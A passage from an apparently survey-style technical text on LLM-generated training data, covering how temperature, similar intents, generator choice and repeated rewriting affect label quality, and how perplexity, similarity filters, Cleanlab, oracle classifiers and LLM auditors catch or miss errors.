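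Whitehouse and colleagues suspected that the problems in Tamil came from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads and writes. If it cuts Tamil words into many small pieces, the model has to make more choices per word and has more chances to make an error. As evidence, they cited GPT-4's slowness and expense in Tamil, which fit this explanation but do not test it. Vamvas and colleagues list the same possibility for Romansh. They also suggest that knowledge of related languages may help a model more with reading than with writing, and that competing written forms may make it unclear which one the model should use. They call all three explanations speculative, though they consider the competing forms especially important.

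The clearest experimental evidence concerns vocabulary. Sinanta and colleagues gave the same models three example texts by native speakers, either alone or together with 300 dictionary entries. The fluency scores are for 15-word sentences:

| Language | Plain prompt | With examples | With examples and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
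| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

The dictionary raised the scores in the three rarest languages, which suggests that missing vocabulary causes part of the problem there. Hitu still scored below 3, the grade for text whose meaning is clear despite some errors, so the dictionary was not enough for that language.

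In Vietnamese and Javanese, the dictionary made the text less fluent. Some Vietnamese entries were correct but uncommon, and the dictionary lacked more familiar alternatives. The Javanese dictionary mainly represented the dialect spoken in Yogyakarta, while an annotator who reviewed the texts spoke another. This difference may explain part of the apparent loss of quality in Javanese.

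## Experiments on generator settings, similar classes and repeated rewriting

Sinanta and colleagues isolated the effect of vocabulary by changing only the dictionary. Other researchers have similarly changed one factor at a time, such as the generator's settings, size or prompt, or the number of times a text passes through the model. Two early experiments used GPT-3-generation models, and later ones tested some of the same effects on newer generators.

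### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every candidate, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random. The *temperature* $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. A candidate with score $z_i$ has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose three candidate words have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The last column gives the chance of drawing the least likely word at least once in 20 such choices, which is $1-(1-p)^{20}$.

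| Temperature | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score 0 at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.003% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 1.3 | 79.3% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 53% |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 changes each draw only slightly, but a text consists of many draws, so the changes add up. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring candidate, which is called *greedy decoding*.

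An unlikely word can improve a generated text or spoil it. In a negative film review, the model may write "plodding" instead of its usual "boring", which adds variety. But it may also write "moving", and because each new word depends on the text so far, the rest of the review may then turn positive.

### Eight tasks at four temperatures

Chung and colleagues tested how temperature affects training data. They had text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, write texts for eight classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, emotions in tweets and the role of a sentence in a medical paper. They compared temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3.

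They also tried suppressing frequent words. After each batch of texts, a program counted the tokens in the data so far and lowered the scores of the 100 most common ones. A token that made up at least 1% of the data lost 7.5 points, which at temperature 1 divides its odds by about 1,800. A change to the scores always takes effect, whereas in the banking study ChatGPT sometimes used words that the prompt had forbidden. The drawback is that this method also suppresses words that are common because they express the label, such as "great" in positive reviews.

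The third factor was whether generation began with real seed examples, 18 for most tasks. Without them, the first prompts contained no examples and later ones contained texts that GPT-3 had already written, so an early mistake could become a model for later texts. For each of the 16 combinations of settings, Chung and colleagues generated three datasets, mostly of 5,600 texts, and trained five small BERT classifiers on each. On average over the eight tasks, the effects were:

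| Change | Label accuracy | Diversity | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Suppression of frequent words | Lower, by more than with temperature | Higher | Higher |
| Real seed examples | Higher | Slightly higher, if without suppression | Higher |

Combining the highest temperature with suppression trained classifiers that were about as accurate as those from high temperature alone.

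A regression across all the datasets related classifier accuracy to three properties of the data, with coefficients of 0.48 for label accuracy, 0.23 for diversity and 0.20 for similarity to real data. Taken literally, ten more points of label accuracy go with about five more points of classifier accuracy when the other two properties stay the same. Comparing the coefficients for label accuracy and diversity doesn't show which matters more, because diversity is an average distance between texts and has a different scale. The regression also pools tasks of unequal difficulty, and the tasks where GPT-3 labels its texts well may also be easier for the classifier.

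Some tasks did not follow the averages. In the emotion task, without seed examples or suppression, about 12% of the tweets generated at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.9 began "No matter what" and went on to give advice. These tweets were out of scope because they expressed none of the six emotions. At 1.3 this opening almost disappeared, but more than half of the tweets began "I'm so", which made the data less diverse than at 0.7.

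The emotion task also had the most out-of-scope texts. One member of the team read 360 texts per task, drawn from all the settings, and judged 21% of the emotion task's tweets to be out of scope. In the other seven tasks, the share was 0 to 4%.

In the medical task, again without seed examples, a higher temperature made the labels more accurate. At low temperatures, GPT-3 kept using the same unsuitable opening when asked for background sentences, and more random sampling stopped this. The task of writing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences failed at every setting. About half the labels were right, no better than chance, and suppressing frequent words hardly improved the classifiers.

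### Why noisier data can train a better classifier

More wrong labels ought to make a training set worse, but variety can outweigh them. Suppose that a classifier is right about 95% of reviews whose wording resembles something in its training data and guesses on the rest, so that it is right about 50% of those. If low-temperature data covers 60% of the wordings that occur in real reviews, the classifier's accuracy is

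$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 77\%.$$

If high-temperature data covers 80% of the wordings, but its extra wrong labels reduce the 95% to 90%, the accuracy is 82%, which is higher than with the less noisy data. If the wrong labels reduced the 95% to 80%, the accuracy would be only 74%. The best temperature therefore depends on how quickly errors increase compared with coverage, which differs from task to task.

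At low temperature, a generator that makes a mistake tends to repeat it, as in the medical task. A classifier can learn a repeated mistake as if it were a rule, which is harder when the mistakes vary. The advantage of the most varied data grew after Chung and colleagues corrected its labels, which suggests that wrong labels had cancelled out some of the benefit of variety.

Sahu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification with Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off in requests to chatbots. As they raised the temperature, fewer texts matched the requested intent, but the best classifiers were trained on data generated at a temperature of around 1.0. They suggest that at lower temperatures the model may copy the seed examples, which produces correct labels but adds nothing new.

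### The trade-off with newer generators

Later experiments confirm that a higher temperature increases variety, but their results conflict on whether it helps training. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from 2024, write questions and answers at three temperatures. To measure realism, they showed GPT-4o one generated example alongside three real ones and counted how often GPT-4o failed to pick the generated one as the worst. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time.

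| Task | Realism at 0.5 → 0.7 → 1.0 | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 83% → 77% → 76% | 42% → 50% → 49% |
| Questions about medical abstracts | 73% → 71% → 62% | 75% → 72% → 72% |
| Predicting a program's output | 53% → 51% → 33% | 22.9% → 20.6% → 20.1% |

Realism fell in all three tasks as the temperature rose. The effect on training is less clear, because the first two tasks had only 100 test questions each and differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. In those two tasks, temperature hardly changed how similar the generated examples were to one another. Each prompt contained a different passage or abstract, which probably supplied most of the variety. In the programming task, a higher temperature made the examples more varied, but the model trained on them performed slightly worse.

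Other recent results on temperature are similarly mixed. *SynAE* (2026) examines generated test cases for software agents. With both generators tested, a higher temperature produced data that covered more of the real cases but contained more examples unlike any real case. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), temperature had a moderate effect on diversity but little effect on the accuracy of the trained model, which depended much more on the number of generated texts. The generator was Phi-4, which was less sensitive to temperature than GPT-4o.

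*Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) compares temperatures from 0.3 to 1 for generating synthetic student answers. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, raising the classifier's AUC from 0.744 to 0.774, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was probably not statistically significant.

Some of the disagreement may come from how long the downstream models trained. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), the standard amount of training was too short for data generated at a temperature of 1.2, because varied texts are harder to fit. With longer training, that data produced a more accurate classifier than data generated at 0.2 or 0.7. Chung and colleagues let each classifier train until it stopped improving, so their comparison was fairer to varied data than one with a fixed, short training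 time.

In an experiment by Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 made generated tweets much more varied and slightly increased the share with correct labels. For *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets*, they had Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from 2025, write tweets about earthquakes, each with a requested place and level of damage. On the first attempt, 30 to 80% of the tweets passed the check for each label, depending on the earthquake. When a tweet failed, the model received an explanation and tried again.

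The checks were crude, however. A tweet passed the location check if the place name appeared anywhere in it. A program checked the damage level by looking up the five most similar real tweets, which a larger Gemma model had labelled. Another Gemma model assigned the requested damage level to only 29 to 57% of the accepted tweets, and it agreed with the labels of the real tweets only slightly more often (32 to 65%). With labels this uncertain, a modest loss of accuracy at high temperatures could go unnoticed. The retries may also favour high temperatures, because at low temperatures a model is more likely to repeat the tweet that has just failed.

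Studies of newer generators have not clearly repeated the fall in label accuracy that Chung and Sahu found. The studies that found worse results at higher temperatures measured realism or closeness to real data, not label accuracy.

### Neighbouring intents

The similarity of the classes affects label fidelity as well. Sahu and colleagues worked with four datasets of requests to chatbots. They gave GPT-3 the name of one intent and ten real examples of it, and asked for more. An oracle classifier then decided which intent each new text expressed. At every temperature tested with GPT-J, an open model of the same period, fidelity was higher for the SNIPS and CLINC150 datasets than for HWU64 and Banking77. The generated texts also helped downstream models more in the first two:

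| Dataset | Intents | Ten real examples per intent | With texts from the smallest GPT-3 | With texts from the largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 7 | 89.7% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 90.3% | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| HWU64 | 64 | 81.4% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 83.4% | 79.3% | 83.6% |

CLINC150 has the most intents, so the number of intents doesn't explain the difference. Its intents cover ten areas of life, whereas all 77 intents in Banking77 concern banking and many differ only in a detail. The size of the generator mattered most where intents were similar. On Banking77, texts from the smallest GPT-3 model made the classifier four points worse, while texts from the largest left it about the same.

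Even the largest model, Davinci, often wrote texts for the wrong banking intent. When the request was for customers topping up an account by card, the oracle accepted only 33% of the texts. These examples show how a text slides into a neighbouring intent:

| Requested intent | Generated text | Intent chosen by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Topping up by card | "My last attempt to top up didn't seem to work, any success?" | Top-up failed |
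| Top-up failed | A card top-up has shown as "Pending" since last night | Top-up pending |
| Top-up pending | "Did my master card top-up fail?" | Top-up failed |

All three texts are fluent and on the right subject. People who write to a bank about topping up often do so because something has gone wrong, so a realistic message about one of these intents easily includes the detail that defines another. Each intent is only one of 77, so the problem would hardly show in an overall error rate.

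The oracle was sometimes wrong too. In one text written for the failed top-up label, a customer has tried a credit card, a debit card and a payment app without success. The oracle labelled it as topping up by card, although the requested label fits at least as well. The oracle was right on 94% of real banking requests, so its mistakes can't explain most of the 67% it rejected, unless it did much worse on generated texts.

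As a further check, Sahu and colleagues showed volunteers groups of five sentences and asked which one, if any, GPT-3 had written. The volunteers made more mistakes at the lower of two temperatures and with the larger models, which matches the oracle's results. But they were trying to spot machine-written sentences, so the test provides little evidence of how many labels were wrong.

One possible cause is that a prompt about a single intent doesn't show how that intent differs from similar ones. Sahu and colleagues tried adding the names of all 150 intents in CLINC150 to the prompt, but fidelity was only 28 to 34%, and the trained classifier's accuracy dropped from 93% to 86%. They concluded that the model could not handle such a long list. The models also had difficulty distinguishing similar intents. When Davinci sorted real requests into three similar banking intents, with ten examples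 of each in the prompt, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 95% for a BERT classifier trained on all the data.

Newer generators still confuse neighbouring intents. In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on Banking77, CLINC150 and a set of conversations with a hospital receptionist robot. They used three methods to turn each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then averaged the lists for each intent's seed examples. A generated text counted as ambiguous if it was closer to another intent's average than to its own. By two of the three methods, more than 40% of Mistral's texts for the hospital robot were ambiguous, compared with less than 20% for the other datasets. The hospital set has only eight intents, but they are broad and overlap.

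These shares are not rates of wrong labels, because some real requests would fail the same test, especially when the average is based on only two seed examples. For the same reason, it is unclear why ambiguity fell in every setting as the number of seed examples rose from two to five. More examples may have improved the texts, as they did for Chung and colleagues, but they also make the averages more reliable.

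Castillo-López and colleagues then asked the generator to rewrite each ambiguous text, and told it which wrong intent the text resembled. The share of ambiguous texts fell after each of three rounds. This suggests that naming one similar intent may work where listing 150 intents had failed. But the share would have fallen somewhat even if naming the intent had no effect, because only the ambiguous texts were rewritten.

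### Generators, datasets and prompts

Comparing the effect of the prompt with that of the generator is harder, because a study has to vary both. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) did so with six open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen-3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo-3 families. The tasks covered sentiment, emotions, parts of speech and the grammatical structure of sentences. Of the four prompts, one contained only basic instructions, one added two real examples, and two included real examples of different difficulty. One of the last two also asked explicitly for ambiguous texts.

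Instead of judging the labels, Lago and colleagues observed how a downstream model learned each text. At intervals during training, they recorded the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to the text's assigned label. The average over $n$ such measurements is the text's *confidence*:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t.$$

A text's *variability* is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. If the probabilities for a text are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, its confidence is 0.65 and its variability is 0.29. A text that the model learns at once has high confidence and low variability, while one it never learns is low on both. Either a wrong label or unusual wording could put a text in the second group, so these measures don't give an error rate.

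The results varied systematically by generator and dataset, but changing the prompt had no consistent effect. Most generated texts for sentiment and emotions were easier to learn than human-written ones. For emotions, Gemma 3 27B produced hardly any difficult examples like those in the real data, even though its prompt included some.

This is good evidence that small changes to a prompt do not reliably change how learnable the data is, but much weaker evidence that prompts don't affect labels. The prompt with two real examples always used the same two, and a program removed near-duplicates before the comparison, which would hide any effect of the prompt on repetition. There was so much repetition that Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed to match the size of the real datasets. In Casula and Tonelli's experiments, by contrast, labels were more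 often correct when the prompt named the category, whichever generator was used.

The structured tasks also caused formatting errors that were rare in classification. For parts of speech, a program replaced 1.6% of the labels on average because they were not on the permitted list. For grammatical structure, where each word must link to another so that the sentence forms a tree, repairs to the structure affected 28%. Llama and Olmo produced so many badly formatted outputs that Lago and colleagues left them out of some comparisons.

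Which generator is best also depends on the dataset. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) compares three generators on eight datasets, using the same simple prompt. For classifying news by topic, the classifier trained on texts from Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 82, and the one trained on texts from GPT-3.5 did worst, with 71. On Conll04, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations, the order was reversed, with 77 for GPT-3.5 and 53 for Llama. Developers therefore have to test generators on their own task instead of relying on a general ranking.

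One difference between generators comes from instruction training. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, and developers train it further on instructions to make an assistant. Zhu and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's texts were more varied in three of four tasks but usually less realistic. When asked for 500 messages from internet discussion groups, it covered 19 of the 20 topics, while the instruction-trained version missed at least six. Instruction training therefore seems to act somewhat like a low temperature, although raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety.

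Zhu and colleagues combined the two by having the base model write drafts and the instruction-trained model correct them. For school mathematics problems, this made the texts more realistic and kept their variety. A small model reached 22.4% accuracy when trained on the drafts and 29.8% when trained on the corrected versions. When trained on problems written entirely by the instruction-trained model, it reached 17.8% in one of the paper's tables and 22.4% in another, so the drafts alone may have had no advantage.

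### Repeated rewriting

A single round of rewriting can thus correct errors, but repeated rewriting gives the meaning more chances to change. In Karne's check of Claude Opus 4.6, 4% of the paraphrases needed correcting. If each round changed the meaning of 4% of the texts still intact, about 34% ($1 - 0.96^{10}$) would have changed after ten rounds.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 150 short English documents from each of three sources (news, book summaries and film scripts) and had a model translate each one into another language and back. They repeated this for 100 rounds, using each round's output as the next round's input. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After each round, the researchers used various scores to compare the wording with the original. They also used FActScore, which breaks a text into single facts and gives the share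 that the original supports, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

In one example, a lorry driver is fined because a load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus is fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation, and an explosion has been added to the story.

The loss depended strongly on the other language. For the news articles, the average changes in FActScore per round were:

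| Model | French | German | Dutch | Vietnamese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.011 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.038 |

These figures can be used to rank the languages but not to measure the total loss. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a fall of 0.038 in every round would bring it to zero after 27 rounds, so the averages evidently do not cover all 100 rounds equally. In a harder test, the text went through both French and Thai in every round, with the two models assigned at random. Only 6% of the facts still had support after ten rounds and 4% after 100, so nearly all of the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

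Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of some languages in training. They also expected a shared alphabet to help, but Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and still did worse than French, German and Dutch.

Repeatedly paraphrasing a text in English is closer to ordinary data augmentation. Mohamed and colleagues did this with 30 news articles, using an instruction to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Facts disappeared more steadily, and the loss had not levelled off after 100 rounds. Alternating between models made the loss worse than using Llama or Mistral alone.

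When Llama repeatedly translated 30 articles into French and back at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed the same. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy fell throughout. Prompts that forbade adding, omitting or changing details also preserved more of the original than a simple request to translate.

Repeated rewriting is stable at low temperatures because the models start repeating earlier sentences. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o-mini, rephrase single sentences 50 times. Under greedy decoding, the same input normally gives the same output, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats itself. Most chains soon reached this point. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". At a temperature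 of 0.7, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. With GPT-4o-mini, switching from greedy decoding to sampling changed the number of different sentences much more than switching between two prompts.

A low temperature can prevent further drift, but it can also preserve an early mistake in every later version. From the same first sentence, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "The story commences with a prologue" in the first round and then alternated between that and a near-copy. The first rewrite dropped the "we", and no later one restored it.

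For at least one kind of drift, greedy decoding is worse from the start. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines whether rewriting changes how certain a statement sounds, as when "may reduce the risk" becomes "reduces the risk". Greedy decoding increased such distortion by 9 to 20%, depending on the model. One possible reason is that the plain statement is often the most likely wording. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so in those cases it would drop the "may" every time, while random sampling sometimes keeps it. When models paraphrased medical texts repeatedly, a growing share of the results sounded more certain than the original, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed. Because the errors lean in one direction, they don't cancel out, and they would make labels wrong in any task that separates firm findings from tentative ones.

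A developer who wants ten versions of a text can keep errors from accumulating by rewriting the original each time instead of the previous version. This works at any temperature, though a single rewriting can still introduce errors.

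## Automatic quality checks and their errors

Developers often use programs to score the texts and catch errors introduced by generation and rewriting. Many of these programs measure something easier to assess, such as how predictable the wording is or how closely it resembles the original, instead of testing whether the label fits.

### Fluency and grammar

A fluency score usually comes from *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token and gives each token $w_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. Over $n$ tokens,

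$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Scrambled text has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Kang and colleagues built a perplexity score into INSPECTOR, a tool that helps people check augmented texts. They computed it with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and rescaled it to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

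Perplexity can miss garbled text. A review that stops mid-sentence may consist entirely of likely words, and a text that repeats itself becomes more predictable with each repetition. Slang and rare names, however, raise the perplexity of good texts.

A text can contain factual errors and still be fluent. "Her temperature was 52 °C, so we sent her home to rest" reads smoothly, although no patient survives such a temperature. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), who also generated the course reviews, call invented medical content the most consequential technical problem in their field. Their examples include made-up contraindications and treatments that don't follow from the case. Such errors pass fluency checks because each sentence makes sense in its context, and they can make the label wrong.

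Clinical text also shows that fluency isn't always desirable. In one of the survey's case studies, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 8,556 reports like those ambulance crews radio to hospitals, and a speech recognition step added realistic transcription errors. Leaving the noisy versions out of the training data lowered the classifier's F1 score by 6.6 points for choosing a care area and 10.6 points for choosing a medical specialty. A strict fluency filter would have removed those versions. The test reports were synthetic too, so the benefit for real radio traffic is unproven.

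A grammar tool such as LanguageTool, which INSPECTOR also uses, checks text against known rules. It catches wrong verb endings and misspellings but not a missing "not", and it penalises tweets that were ungrammatical before editing. Comparing the edited text's score with the original's would help, because only a drop suggests that the edit caused the fault.

### Word overlap and embeddings

Similarity checks compare a rewritten text with its original. In *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each sentence in their training data. They kept a paraphrase only if the average of four similarity measures was between 0.3 and 0.95. The lower limit is meant to remove paraphrases that drift from the original meaning, and the upper limit removes near-copies.

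The filter would accept "I do like it" as a paraphrase of "I do not like it":

| Measure | Calculation for the two sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared characters | 9 of the 10 different characters occur in both | 0.90 |
| Shared words | 4 of the 5 different words occur in both | 0.80 |
| Edit similarity | Deleting 4 of 16 characters turns one into the other | 0.75 |
| Shared three-character sequences | 9 of 15 occur in both | 0.60 |
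| Average | | 0.76 |

If the last measure counts three-word sequences instead, it is zero and the average is 0.61, still well within the limits. By contrast, "It doesn't appeal to me" preserves the meaning but scores below 0.3, so the filter would reject it. The measures count what two sentences share and give no extra weight to the word that decides the label.

In a longer sentence, a missing "not" changes the score even less. In a 30-word sentence, the average can exceed 0.95, and the filter would then remove the faulty text as a near-copy. It would for the same reason remove a correct text with one harmless change.

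*Embedding similarity* tries to compare meanings instead of spellings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Comparing embeddings is more likely to identify "It doesn't appeal to me" as a paraphrase, because the wording need not match. But a sentence about liking something and one about disliking it often have close embeddings too, because they share a subject. High similarity is therefore better evidence that two texts are about the same thing than that they make the same claim.

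Embeddings can also help find near-duplicates. *Ada-Instruct* (Cui and Wang, 2023) discards a generated instruction when its similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold. In a sentiment dataset, such a filter might discard one of the two sentences about liking something, even if both had correct labels. The downstream model would then be trained without a pair that shows how "not" changes the sentiment.

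Some pipelines depend heavily on rewritten questions keeping the meaning of the originals. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each opinion-survey question in 25 ways. They paired every variant with the answer that most members of one group, such as Democrats, had given to the original question. A variant that dropped a "not" would therefore attribute to the group an opinion most of its members reject.

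Liu and colleagues' results provide an indirect check on whether the variants kept the original meaning, because the models were trained only on the variants and tested on the original questions. Depending on the mix of Democratic and Republican answers in training, the models' answers matched the Democrats' on anywhere from 0 to 99% of the questions where they matched either group's. This range would hardly be possible if most variants had changed the meaning. But with 25 variants per question, a few with reversed meanings could easily go unnoticed.

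### A classifier's confidence in the label

Another way to find mislabelled texts is to train a classifier on the dataset and look for labels to which it assigns a low probability. INSPECTOR does this with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. The data is split into, for example, five parts. A classifier trains on four and predicts the labels of the fifth, and this is repeated until every text has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it.

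Cleanlab's method sets a separate threshold for each class, because some classes are harder to recognise than others. The threshold for "positive" is the average probability of being positive among the texts labelled positive. If this average is 0.85, a text labelled negative but given a 0.93 probability of being positive is probably mislabelled.

This works best for isolated errors, where most similar texts have the right label. It is much less effective when the generator repeats a mistake. GPT-3, for example, often opened background sentences with "The purpose of this study was", which introduces an objective. If half the sentences with this opening were labelled background and half objective, the classifier would give each label a probability of about 50% and flag neither group. If nearly all of them were labelled background, the classifier would learn to make the same mistake.

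A correctly labelled text can also have a low probability because it is difficult or unusual, like a sarcastic review. Discarding every suspicious text would therefore remove some of the variety that augmentation is supposed to add.

### Oracle classifiers

An oracle classifier does not learn the generator's mistakes because it is trained on separate, real data. It can detect that sentences beginning "The purpose of this study was" state objectives, even if the generator often labels them as background. Its main weakness is text that fits none of the labels, such as the nonsense that passed the filter in the hate speech experiments.

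An oracle needs plenty of real labelled data, which people who augment data usually lack. Aperstein and Apartsin trained a topic detector on about 2,000 real pieces of student feedback. It scored an F1 of 0.77 on held-out feedback and covered only nine of the corpus's 20 topics. As an oracle for the synthetic reviews, it would have missed many correct topics and could not have checked labels for the other eleven.

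A check with good overall accuracy can also be weak on particular classes. The oracle for banking requests, for example, probably made most of its errors among similar intents, where the generator also made most of its mistakes. So it may have been much less accurate on the requests whose labels were most in doubt.

### Language models as auditors

An auditor is a language model that receives a text and its label and checks whether they match. It needs no training data for the task, and it can reject texts that belong to no class if its instructions allow this. It can also check each label of a review separately, as the auditors of the course reviews did.

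The main risk is that the auditor has the same blind spots as the generator. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that such an auditor may approve the generator's errors. This could have happened in one case from their survey. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 simulated messages from patients recovering from caesarean sections, each meant to match one of four levels of urgency. When the same model later classified 750 messages, it chose the requested level for 98% of them.

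This result could mean that nearly all the labels are right, but if GPT-4o-mini wrongly considers some kind of bleeding harmless, it would make the same mistake when writing the message and when judging it. A much smaller model, BioBERT, reached almost the same accuracy (97.5%) after training on such messages, so the labels follow a consistent pattern, but a clinician would have to judge whether it is medically correct. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that scoring and filtering with language models introduces biases specific to the model used.

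### Testing the course-review auditor

One can test an auditor's reliability by giving it labels known to be right or wrong. Aperstein and Apartsin did this with two collections of real student feedback that people had already labelled. They made three versions of each sampled review, 1,200 in all, with the same text but different labels. One version kept the human labels, one reversed the sentiments, and one added a topic that the review did not mention.

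The auditor was gpt-4.1-mini, the lenient model that scored the whole synthetic corpus. It made 2,482 separate decisions:

| Label shown to the auditor | Correct decision | How often it decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original human label | Accept | 69% |
| Reversed sentiment | Reject | 89% |
| Added topic | Reject | 87% |

Overall, 78% of its decisions were correct. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for chance agreement:

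$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here chance would produce about 50% agreement, so $\kappa = (0.78 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.56$. The auditor therefore achieved a little more than half of the possible improvement over chance.

The auditor and the generator of the course reviews, gpt-5-nano, are both OpenAI models, so Aperstein and Apartsin repeated the test with Google's gemini-2.5-flash, which reached a kappa of 0.62. They conclude that the audit doesn't just reflect something the OpenAI models share. But students wrote all the texts in this test, so it can't show whether an OpenAI auditor is too lenient towards text from an OpenAI generator.

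A second comparison better tests whether gpt-5.2, the strict OpenAI auditor, favoured text from its own model family. Llama-3.3-70B and glm-4.6 audited the same 250 synthetic reviews and found the requested topic for 74% and 73% of labels, against 77% for gpt-5.2. This gives little sign of favouritism, at least for topics. All these auditors could still make the same mistakes, which a human reader would notice.

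When the lenient auditor accepted a label in the test on real reviews, the label was right 88% of the time. This figure depends on the share of labels that were right to begin with, which was a little over half. If only 400 of 1,000 labels were right and the auditor's error rates stayed the same, it would accept 276 of the right labels and 66 of the 600 wrong ones, so only 81% of the accepted labels would be right. It would also reject the other 124 right labels.

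### Correcting the observed rate

If an auditor's error rates are known, one can correct the share of labels it accepts. *Sensitivity* is the share of right labels that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong labels that it rejects. If $t$ is the true share of right labels, then

$$\text{observed} = t \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-t)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term counts the right labels it accepts, and the second counts the wrong labels it accepts by mistake. Solving for $t$ gives

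$$t = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the synthetic corpus, the strict auditor accepted 42% of the sentiments. With a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 89%, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.42 + 0.89 - 1}{0.69 + 0.89 - 1} = \frac{0.31}{0.58} \approx 0.53.$$

The human annotators' figure was only 38%, so the correction moves the estimate further away from it.

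One reason is that the calculation mixes two auditors, combining the 42% from gpt-5.2 with the sensitivity and specificity of gpt-4.1-mini. But using gpt-4.1-mini's own result makes the discrepancy larger. It accepted 58% of the sentiments (averaged over reviews), which the formula corrects to 81%, more than twice the human figure.

The strict auditor accepted every sentiment in 21% of the reviews in its sample, while the lenient one did so in 37.5% of the whole corpus. On the reviews that both judged, they agreed on 79% of the sentiments. Their disagreements on the other 21% are enough to explain the 16-point gap between their overall rates if the lenient auditor accepted the label in nearly all of those cases. Two other inexpensive auditors agreed with gpt-5.2 even less often, gpt-4o-mini on 72% of the sentiments and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 68%.

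### Why error rates from real reviews may not carry over

The formula assumes that an auditor makes errors at the same rates on synthetic reviews as on real ones. For the lenient auditor, this assumption is hard to reconcile with the human check. If 38% of the synthetic reviews are correctly labelled, as the human check found, the auditor must have accepted at least about 30% of the wrong labels to reach an overall acceptance rate of 58%. On real reviews, it accepted only 11% of the reversed sentiments.

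The wrong labels in the test were probably easier to detect than those in the synthetic corpus. Reversing a sentiment turns clear praise into clear criticism, or vice versa. In the synthetic corpus, a third of the requested sentiments were neutral, and a typical error might be a mild complaint where the prompt asked for a neutral remark. An auditor that rejects nearly all reversed sentiments may still accept many errors like this.

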